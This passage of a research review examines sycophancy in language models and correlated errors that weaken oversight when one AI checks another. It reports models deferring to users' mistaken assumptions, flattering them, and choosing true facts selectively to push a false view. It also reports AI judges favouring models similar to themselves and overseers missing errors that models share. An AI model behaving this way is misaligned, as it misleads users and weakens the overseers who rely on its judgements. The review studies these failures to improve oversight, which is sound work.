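The test used 349 claims about the wider world, such as whether daily social media use makes adolescents more anxious and depressed. A user is very unlikely to know something about such a claim that a language model doesn't. Other models wrote 32 prompts about each claim, some sceptical and some credulous, and tried to avoid including new evidence. Two AI judges screened the prompts and removed the few that contained any.

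The judges also rated how confident each prompt and reply sounded by estimating what its writer would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true. For each claim, Botas and colleagues fitted a line relating the log-odds of the replies to the log-odds of the prompts. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves, on average, a fifth as far in log-odds as the user's.

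The table gives scores for six flagship models and converts them into probabilities. It shows how a model's reply to a claim it would otherwise rate 50% likely changes when the user sounds 80% sure rather than 20% sure. That is roughly the difference between the average credulous prompt and the average sceptical one.

| Model | Score in conversation | Reply moves from … to … | Score under instruction | Reply moves from … to … |
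|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 40% to 60% | 70 | 27% to 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 44% to 56% | 65 | 29% to 71% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 45% to 55% | 34 | 38% to 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 48% to 52% | 18 | 44% to 56% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 48% to 52% | 17 | 44% to 56% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | stays at 50% | 19 | 43% to 57% |

In conversation, several of these models hardly follow the user on claims of this kind. Suppose the reviewer is 70% sure of a claim on which the AI would otherwise be undecided. With a score of 28, the AI would reply as if the claim were 56% likely, and if she treated the reply as independent evidence, she would become 75% sure. With a score of 7, she would become about 71% sure.

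Every model follows the user more when the prompt assigns a task instead of asking a question. In one of Botas and colleagues' examples, a doctor writes that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report that supports discharge. They counted only prompts where it matters whether the assumption is true, and left out harmless cases such as preparing one side of a debate. A model could do the task and still point out that the assumption is doubtful. At a score of 70, the undecided AI would write as if the reviewer's claim were 64% likely, and she would end at 81%.

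The higher scores under instruction are a particular problem for oversight because the overseer often gives the AI its instructions and then reviews the result. If her instructions contain a mistaken assumption, the output is likely to repeat it, and there it may look like the AI's own finding.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. It hardly changed when Botas and colleagues used different judges or different sets of claims. But in conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. A model may therefore score near zero because it follows the user on one set of prompts and moves away from the user on the other. A low score also doesn't prove good judgement, since a model that never changed its answer would score zero. Each test consisted of a single message and a single reply, so the results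 don't show what happens when a user persists.

### The wording of the request

How much models move also depends on how the user asks. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models the same situations in eight versions. One version was neutral, and others added a line in which the user sounded confident or hesitant, asked for reassurance, mentioned that other people agreed, or described being upset. The situations included posts by people an online community had judged in the wrong, and statements that rest on an unsupported assumption, such as one about what someone else is thinking.

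In a check on a subset of items, asking for reassurance increased agreement with the unsupported statements by 22 percentage points and approval of people in the wrong by 15 points. Different wordings of the request gave similar results. A user's need for reassurance is not evidence that she is right, so this extra agreement can't be a rational response. Emotional distress increased approval of people in the wrong by about 5 points and had no consistent effect on agreement with the unsupported statements. Asking the model to judge independently reduced agreement by 20 and 4 points.

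Huang and colleagues also measure how unstable each model's judgement is. They compare every pair of versions of an item and calculate the share of pairs in which one version produces a sycophantic answer and the other doesn't. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.23 on the unsupported statements. It would score 0.25 if, for every statement, exactly one of the eight versions differed from the other seven in whether it produced a sycophantic answer.

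A stable model can still be a poor adviser. On open-ended requests for advice, several models usually took the user's side however the request was worded, so they scored low on instability. They resemble the AI that checks the reviewer's argument and never objects. For the unstable models, the value of agreement depends on the prompt. A user who asked for reassurance and got it should give the answer less weight than the same answer to a neutral question.

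### Where in training sycophancy arises

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training it learns to predict text, in instruction tuning it learns from examples of requests and good responses, and in preference training it learns to produce the kinds of responses that people rated more highly. Researchers have usually blamed preference training for sycophancy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer, and that models trained to predict human preferences often give such answers higher scores too.

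Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. They used three existing tests. The first measures how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The second measures how often it sides with the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language research (50% would be neutral). The third measures how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table averages the published results over the three models.

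| Test | Pre-training | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. For one model, OLMo 3, the largest rise in siding with the user's opinions came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

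A model trained only to predict text already gives answers that match the user's view 72% of the time. Text that opens with someone's opinions probably tends to continue with similar ones, and the model may have learned that pattern.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the agreement in the training data. They took the difference between a model's internal activity when it gave the agreeing answer and when it gave the disagreeing one, then measured how strongly each training example produced activity in that direction. For two of the three models, instruction data and preference data had average scores that were about the same or slightly different, depending on the method. But the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all instruction data.

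This is fairly good evidence that preference training isn't the main direct cause in these three models, but it doesn't rule out a role for human preferences. In the preference data, the rewarded responses scored higher than the penalised ones. Also, larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of the instruction data, so a tendency to agree could have passed from people to the large models and then to the small ones. Factual mistakes could pass from one model to another in the same way.

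### When one AI checks another

A user who suspects that an AI is following her opinion might ask a second AI. If she includes her opinion in both prompts, however, it can influence both answers. Two AIs that each endorse 63.7% of wrong opinions would both endorse 41% of them, even if each yielded independently of the other. Leaving her opinion out prevents this, but the two AIs may still make the same mistakes because they have learned from similar material. An overseer who uses one AI to check another's work faces the same difficulty.

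In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option questions, and how 349 models answered about 12,000 questions that mostly had ten options. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. If models chose among the wrong answers at random, this would happen 33% of the time on the four-option questions and 13% on the others. The actual averages were 60% and 42%.

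The error correlation φ doesn't measure how often two parties who are both wrong give the same wrong answer. On a true-or-false claim, they always do. With more options, they can give different wrong answers, and the overseer can tell from their disagreement that at least one of them is wrong. If wrong answers were random, the two would disagree on 67% of the four-option questions they both got wrong. At the rate Kim and colleagues found, they disagree on only 40%.

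Choosing a checker from another company would have done little to avoid the problem on the four-option questions, where two models from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than an average pair. On the ten-option questions, sharing a company added 7 points and sharing a basic architecture added 8. Some similarities have no obvious explanation. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, which were about 22% of the total.

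Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity with a quantity they call CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each samples an option from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the agreement between two independent models with the same accuracies whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is therefore 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. Unlike φ, it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

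In the dependent column of the reviewer's original table, she and the AI agreed on 78 claims in 100. They would have agreed on 62 if they had been independent. CAPA is therefore 0.16/0.38, or 0.42, while φ is 0.44. The two measures are equal when both parties give definite answers to true-or-false questions and are equally accurate.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. One judge, the largest Qwen2.5 model in the test, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

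Across all judges, the score a model received correlated with its similarity to the judge at 0.84 on average. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because an accurate model tends to resemble an accurate judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and significant for every judge.

Kim and colleagues found that shared mistakes distorted scores when they used one model's answers as the marking key for the others. The judge model marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken. An overseer who uses a weaker AI to check a stronger one can therefore expect false alarms as well as missed errors.

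Differences between models are also useful in training. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues had small models label data and trained larger models on the labels. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes before training. The small model got some questions right that the larger one got wrong even when trained on the correct answers instead. When trained on the small model's labels, the larger model got 42% of these questions right, so it had learned something from the small model that the correct answers hadn't taught it.

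The same researchers found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same trend. This is discouraging because, although better models make fewer errors, another AI overseeing them may be less likely to catch the errors that remain.

### Nine judges

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their nine votes counted as about two independent ones. On two of the three datasets, each judge decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the third, each judge chose between two explanations of a short story. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

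Kohli compared the majority's actual accuracy with its calculated accuracy if judges with the same individual error patterns had erred independently.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority accuracy | Best single judge | Shortfall from independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 points |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 points |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 points |

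On two of the datasets, the best judge alone did better than all nine together, though someone without an answer key wouldn't know which judge was best. Even methods that used the correct answers to weight the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than it appeared. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 91% of these. By Kohli's calculation, nine independent judges of this quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had been independent. On 29 of the 51 they all gave the same wrong answer, so a user comparing their answers would have seen no sign of a mistake.

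The same data show what an overseer loses by using one of these judges to check another. When two parties have the same error rate *e*, the formula for joint errors gives a simple correction rate:

(1 − *e*)(1 − φ)

An average judge was wrong on about 32% of the MNLI items, so an equally accurate, independent checker would be right on 68% of the judge's errors. At the average φ of 0.39, this falls to 41%. But φ ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs of judges. If all judges were equally accurate, a checker would correct 57% of the other judge's errors in the least similar pair and only 27% in the most similar pair. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal for an overseer who can use only one checker.

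### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Two models can get the same questions wrong without having learned from a common source, because some questions are hard, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's mixture of easy and hard problems.

Kim and colleagues partly avoid this objection by looking only at questions that both models missed, so the measure doesn't rise just because hard questions make both fail. However, two models could still choose the same wrong answer simply because it is more tempting than the others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that neither their measure nor CAPA accounts for this. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty isn't a major reason capable models make similar mistakes.

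In the most direct test, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators had disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors among the items within each group. This preserved the effect of difficulty but broke any other link between the judges. On MNLI, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Difficulty accounted for only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three. Across the datasets, 66% to 87% of the shortfall remained unexplained. The test is limited because a sentence that people find easy may still be hard for every language model.

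Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem for the claim that better models make more similar mistakes. If the key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, the researcher records a shared error. Suppose two models answer four-option questions, err independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. They should give the same wrong answer on 33% of the questions they both miss. The table shows what a researcher would measure if 3% of the key's answers were wrong.

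| True accuracy of both models | Same answer when both are marked wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 73% | 0.19 |

The faulty answer keys hardly change the results for weaker models, which make many more real errors than false ones. Stronger models make few real errors together, so most of their recorded joint errors are questions with faulty keys that both models answered correctly. A small share of faulty keys could therefore make mistakes appear more similar as models get stronger, even if every model erred independently.

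Faulty answer keys can't explain everything that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found. They add very little to the similarity of models that are often wrong, yet almost every pair of models in Kim and colleagues' data matched more often than chance would predict. The Google and Writer models shared errors on more than a fifth of all questions, far more than faulty keys could produce. But faulty keys may account for some of the rise in similarity among the most accurate models.

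Human ratings cause a similar problem. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and counted the difference between a model's rating and a human's as the model's error. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. But any mistake in the human rating becomes part of both models' measured errors. Even if the two models made independent mistakes, their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.5 if the human ratings were as noisy as theirs.

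Kohli's answer keys are probably better, since each is based on labels from 100 annotators. But where the annotators split almost evenly, the minority label may be defensible, even if nine models choose it.

To measure how many errors a checker can catch, an overseer should still count errors that both AIs make on hard questions. But if the answer key is wrong, there was no error to catch, and including the question makes the checker look less useful than it is. Checking the answer key by hand on a sample of the questions both AIs missed would show how often this happens.

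## Experiments and simulations with users who hear their own view back

A chatbot that follows its user's view can offer examples, arguments and facts to support it. If the user counts each of these as new evidence, a long conversation can raise her confidence much more than a single statement of agreement could.

### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a user trying to discover a pattern. She sees some initial data, which make some hypotheses more probable than others. She picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and tells the AI. An unbiased AI would ignore her choice and show her an example from the world. The sycophantic AI shows her an example of what she would see if her hypothesis were true. She assumes the example came from the world and updates her beliefs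 by Bayes' rule.

Suppose 100 users have the same data, which make rule A 60% probable, rule B 30% and rule C 10%. About 60 of them name A, 30 name B and 10 name C. Each user then sees a series of examples of the rule she named, and if the examples are enough to tell the rules apart, she becomes almost certain of that rule. If the true rule is C, the same 10 or so users who named it before the conversation believe it afterwards, but all 100 are now almost certain of the rule they named. Examples from the world would have followed the true rule and led all 100 to C.

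Batista and Griffiths prove the general result by averaging over the hypotheses the user might name and the examples the AI might then give. On average, an example doesn't change the probability the user assigns to each hypothesis, because the AI's examples turn up exactly as often as she would predict. For example, if she thinks hypothesis A is 60% probable, she names A and gets an example of it 60% of the time. But an individual user repeatedly sees examples that fit one hypothesis, so her confidence in it rises.

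The result doesn't depend much on how the user picks her hypothesis. If she picks again before every example, using her latest beliefs, her chance of becoming certain of a rule still equals the probability she first gave it. If all 100 users instead name the most probable rule and stick to it, they all become certain of A. This changes the average belief, but each user still ends up with the rule she would have guessed at the start.

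The argument doesn't require confirmation bias. The user weighs each example correctly, given what she assumes about its source, and would accept evidence against her hypothesis if she got any. Her only mistake is to treat the examples as independent of what she told the AI. They would support her hypothesis just as often if it were false, like the agreement of Goldman's non-discriminating reflector.

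### A number game with an answer key

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. In Wason's version, people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. They mostly propose triples that fit the rule they already have in mind. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" tries 8-10-12, learns that it fits, and may never find out that the actual rule is any three increasing numbers.

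In the new version, the AI chose the triples and the rule was that all three numbers were even. The researchers recruited 557 people online and divided them into five groups, each of which talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 under different instructions. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The first triple was always 2-4-6. The table shows the results for four of the groups.

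| How the AI chose later triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed random list, ignoring the participant's rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about the choice | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The unmodified chatbot in the last row had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm. Its users became slightly more confident, and about 94% of them ended with a wrong rule. People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often. Those who still failed to find it had seen evidence against their guesses, so a large fall in confidence was appropriate.

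The AI instructed to confirm users' guesses never showed anyone a false example, because its triples also had to obey the true rule. Its selection was misleading because it left out triples that obeyed the true rule but didn't fit the user's guess. Among the even numbers up to 100, there are 125,000 possible triples, but only 48 go up by two. If an AI picks at random from all the triples the true rule allows, 8-10-12 is about 2,600 times as probable under "even numbers going up by two" as under "even numbers". A Bayesian who assumed random picks would become nearly certain of the narrower rule after one such example, whereas 2-8-14 would immediately rule it out. The participants' confidence rose much less, so they were either already fairly confident or unwilling to treat the examples as random picks.

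The random triples also did better than those chosen to contradict the participant. For someone who suspects "goes up by two", the triple 2-8-14 refutes that rule but still suggests that the numbers go up in equal steps. A random triple, such as 40-6-22, refutes many narrow rules at once. An AI that always opposes the user still chooses its examples based on her view, which may be why they were less informative than random ones.

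Praise alone doesn't seem to explain the poor results. In the fifth group, the AI was told to validate participants enthusiastically but not told which triples to choose, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. That is about twice the rate for the unmodified chatbot, but both rates are so low that chance could account for much of the difference.

The experiment supports some of these comparisons better than others. The confirming and disconfirming groups clearly differed in confidence, but the difference in their discovery rates wasn't statistically significant. The equivalence test for the confirming and unmodified chatbots allowed discovery rates to differ by up to 11.9 points, twice the unmodified chatbot's rate, and found the two equivalent. The fivefold comparison was exploratory, but the gap is large, with a 95% interval of 13 to 34 points. About 16% of the random group gave no final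 confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. Even if a fifth of the random group had dropped out and all of them had failed, its discovery rate would be about 24%.

### A simulated conversation

Kartik Chandra and three colleagues published a simulation in February 2026 that follows a user through 100 rounds of conversation. PPC Land, a trade news site, describes the design. The user starts out giving a 50% probability to each of two answers, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she states an opinion, choosing each answer with the probability she currently gives it. The AI privately looks at two facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood, so it should multiply the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5.

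With probability π, the AI is sycophantic and reports whatever will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated, inventing a fact if necessary. Otherwise, it is impartial and truthfully reports one of the two facts at random. The user assumes the AI is always impartial. Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as a conversation in which confidence in the falsehood rises over time, and call the spiral catastrophic if she ever becomes more than 99% sure of the falsehood. They ran 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π.

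Catastrophic spirals were very rare when the AI was always impartial. They happened in half the conversations when it was always sycophantic, because every reply supported whatever the user had said and chance decided which answer she settled on. Even at a sycophancy rate of π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial AI.

The simulation also included an AI that invented facts at the same rate but chose them at random. It caused catastrophic spirals too, but significantly fewer at every positive value of π. The additional spirals with the first AI were therefore due to its inventions following the user's view, not to unreliability alone.

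Chandra and colleagues then prevented the sycophantic AI from inventing anything, though it could still choose which of its two facts to report. Spirals became much less common, but were still significantly more common than with an impartial AI, even at π = 0.1. The table gives rates calculated from the published settings for a conversation of unlimited length. The simulated rates are somewhat lower because each conversation is limited to 100 rounds.

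| Share of sycophantic replies (π) | Catastrophic spirals if the AI can invent facts | Catastrophic spirals if it reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

A truthful AI can mislead a user because some true facts point towards a false answer. If the user states the false answer, an impartial AI reports a fact that supports it 40% of the time. An AI that looks at two facts and reports the one that better fits the user's answer supports it 64% of the time, because it disagrees only when both facts point to the truth. The user gives this selected fact the weight that would be right for a random one.

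Honesty protects users much less when the AI has more facts to choose from. With ten facts instead of two, it could find a true one that supported the falsehood 99.4% of the time, making it almost as harmful as an AI that invents facts. On any disputed question, a language model has far more than ten true statements to choose from. Requiring it to cite real sources therefore does little to protect users from selective evidence, unless it must also give a fair sample of the evidence.

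### What warnings can do

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic AI chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic (π). She estimates both π and the answer to the question as she goes. According to PPC Land, the chart of spiral rates runs up to 60% for naive users but only to 1.5% for informed ones.

Probability theory explains most of this drop. A reasoner who starts at even odds and understands her source correctly will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99. If it happened more often, she would be wrong more than 1% of the time when she was 99% sure. The informed user doesn't know π, so for her this limit applies to the average rate over the values she considers possible, and the rate can be higher at some of them.

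Knowing about sycophancy doesn't remove the problem. When the probability of a sycophantic response (π) was between 0.1 and 0.5, simulated users who knew the AI could be sycophantic still spiraled into false beliefs significantly more often than users with an impartial AI. The AI is impartial often enough that they can't dismiss what it reports, and they may underestimate how often it follows their view. Spirals became less common above 0.6 because constant agreement is easy to detect. Users then ignore the AI and stay near 50% confidence, so they avoid the false belief but don't learn the truth.

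A sycophantic AI that could report only true facts misled informed users more than one that could invent facts. An AI that invents facts can support the user every time, and that consistency reveals its sycophancy. An AI that must choose between two true facts sometimes has to contradict the user, which makes it look more impartial than it is.

Chandra and colleagues conclude from their simulation that even an ideal Bayesian is vulnerable, but the contrast between the two users qualifies this result. The user who spirals half the time reasons correctly from her assumptions, yet she is certain that the AI is impartial, and nothing it does can change her mind about that. This false assumption, an extreme form of correlation neglect, causes most of the damage. A user who understood the AI correctly would face a small risk, though small risks matter when more than a billion people use chatbots.

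Real warnings contain much less information than the informed user has, and people may not act on them. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants got information about the accuracy of an AI's recommendations. One type of recommendation was right 73% of the time. Those given this information put its accuracy at 71% and the others put it at 65%, but both groups changed their own estimates in much the same way. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He recognised that the chatbot was flattering him but was still taken in.

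### How much depends on the model's assumptions

Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their parameter values somewhat arbitrarily. They report that the absolute rates fall if the user starts more confident in the truth or if the threshold for a catastrophic spiral is stricter, but that the comparisons between conditions stay the same.

A user's starting belief strongly affects her chance of a catastrophic spiral, in which she becomes 99% sure of a falsehood. Suppose the AI can invent facts and is sycophantic half the time, and the conversation has unlimited length. The chance is 31% for a user who starts at 50%, about 0.4% for one who starts 88% sure of the truth, and 93% for one who starts 88% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial AI, the last user's chance would be only 6%.

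There is a tipping point between these outcomes. With an AI that can invent facts, the user's belief tends to move towards the falsehood when the probability she gives the truth is below 0.6 − 0.1/π, which is 0.4 at π = 0.5. If π is below about 0.17, there is no tipping point, so her belief always tends back towards the truth and only a run of bad luck can produce a spiral. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, also find two stable outcomes, one of them delusional, in a different kind of model. Their user, unlike Chandra and colleagues', has internal biases and enjoys flattery. The split between people who find the truth and people who become deluded therefore doesn't seem to depend on one set of equations.

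The simulated user gets information only from the AI. If she also saw one impartial fact from elsewhere in every round, a tipping point would exist only if π were above a third. A user who reads independently or talks to other people might therefore be safe with a moderately sycophantic AI that would mislead her if she relied on it alone.

The value of π for current chatbots, meaning the probability that a reply is the most flattering one available, is also unclear. Chandra and colleagues took 50% to 70% as a rough guide, based on measurements of 2025 models, but several of the 2026 flagship models that Botas and colleagues tested hardly followed users' views in conversation. Neither measurement is an estimate of π. The simulation gives good reason to think the mechanism is possible, but it can't show how often it happens.

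### Political opinions and personal disputes

The number game has correct answers, so Batista and Griffiths could tell when confidence was misplaced. The larger experiments with people are about political opinions and personal disputes, where nobody can mark an answer right or wrong. These experiments can show that agreement makes people more certain, but usually not that it makes them less accurate.

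*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which had instructions to validate their views, instructions to question them, or no added instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

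Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants considered the questioning chatbots highly biased and the validating ones unbiased, even though the validating chatbots' agreement was the weakest evidence.

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the participant's view, and others agreed or disagreed without giving facts. One-sided facts were the main reason participants' views became more extreme and more certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the number game, where the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. It also suggests that users who discount compliments could still be misled by selectively chosen facts.

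In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal disputes in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants read about a dispute from an online forum and imagined being the person whom forum readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI-written reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

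| Experiment | Feeling in the right (1–7), agreeing reply compared with critical one | Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of the reply varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

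Nobody knows who was in the right in the 800 live conversations. But Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so about the same share of participants should have been in the right in both groups. The two groups' average conviction still differed by about a point, so it depended partly on which chatbot participants got. At least one group must have been too sure or not sure enough, though we can't tell which from the experiment.

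No group received a neutral reply, so the design also can't show how much an agreeing chatbot increases certainty on its own. Some of the difference between the groups may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took attempts at neutrality as approval.

Shared evidence is also a problem in personal disputes, because a chatbot's only information about the quarrel comes from the user. Even an honest reply that she behaved well can't confirm that she described the other person fairly. The reply may still help if she has misjudged what people generally consider acceptable.

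Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title included the first and third experiments. The researchers added the second for the 2026 version in *Science*. In it, they told participants that the reply came either from an AI or from another person. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but the reply influenced them just as much. Labeling the source as an AI is different from warning that it is sycophantic, but here too, lower trust didn't reduce influence.

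### Accuracy and approval

Participants in all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the two experiments that presented the replies only as AI-written, participants were also 13% more willing to return to the agreeing AI.

It can be rational to trust an AI somewhat more after it agrees with you. Suppose the reviewer is 70% sure of a claim and thinks an AI is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). If the AI answers independently and agrees with her, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to 57%, because a good AI would agree with her more often than a useless one. But a sycophantic AI would agree even more often than a good one. If she doesn't consider that the AI might be sycophantic, its agreement increases her trust, and she gives its agreement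 more weight next time.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared approval with accuracy in four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary model and three instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. All four were right on 53% to 54% of neutral exam questions, so the instructions hadn't made any of them noticeably less knowledgeable. But their accuracy differed greatly on factual questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

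The researchers then assigned 200 people to the four versions and had each person discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

| Version | Accuracy after pressure | Discussions in which the opinion changed | Opinion became stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 36% | 19% | 14% |
| Ordinary | 60% | 38% | 28% | 4% |
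| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 36% | 28% | 7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 39% | 26% | 10% |

Users rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Its average trust rating on a five-point scale was 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. Users rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already quite agreeable. A developer who relied on these ratings would reject the version that best resisted pressure, and couldn't tell that the strongly sycophantic one was almost useless as a check on a mistaken user.

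The effects on users' opinions were smaller than those in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. The four versions didn't differ significantly in how often users changed their opinions or in how much their confidence changed on average. Confidence fell more often with the objective version than with the ordinary one, but the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also used less divisive topics than gun control or abortion, and the questions had no answer key.

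Another 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on two emails they had written. Drafts improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and final quality didn't differ significantly between versions. Better criticism may make little difference to simple complaint emails. Results might differ when users hold mistaken beliefs about the task. Naveed and Fain cite a 2026 experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues, which found that sycophantic help could make it harder for novices to correct misconceptions in a technical problem.

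The objective version's lower ratings don't prove that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on one set of questions and users' approval in discussions of a different set, so users never rated an AI that had just given in to them on a factual mistake. The instructions also changed both the AI's warmth and its willingness to disagree. Users may have disliked the objective version's manner. If so, a developer could make it friendlier without making its agreement weaker evidence.

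## Experiments in which people and AI judge the same items

To measure how many of an AI's errors people can catch, researchers need both to judge the same items, and the right answers must be known. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published the largest known study of this kind on tasks related to AI safety, covering 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items ask whether an AI assistant is deceiving someone or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Others are about facts, cultural customs, logic puzzles or which of two replies a user preferred.

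The study's 416 online workers made 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item alone, three others used one kind of AI help, and another three used a second kind. The researchers treated the most common of three answers as a human committee's verdict.

### How many errors people catch without help

The unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. They often failed on different items. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. Results were similar for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was wrong on 13.2% of items where the committee was right, and always knowing which to believe would have given 76.6% accuracy.

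The committees were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong. If their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, they would have been right on 62.5%, so dependence reduced their value as a check by about two-fifths. Sonnet can't have influenced them directly, because they hadn't seen its answers. The likely causes of the dependence are items that are hard for everyone, shared background and mistakes in the answer keys. The researchers don't know who used the internet, so some workers may also have consulted a chatbot privately.

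Human committees were a better check on a model than a second model was. On held-out items, the committees' errors were less correlated with a model's errors (φ = 0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with Gemini's (φ = 0.60). The committees also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

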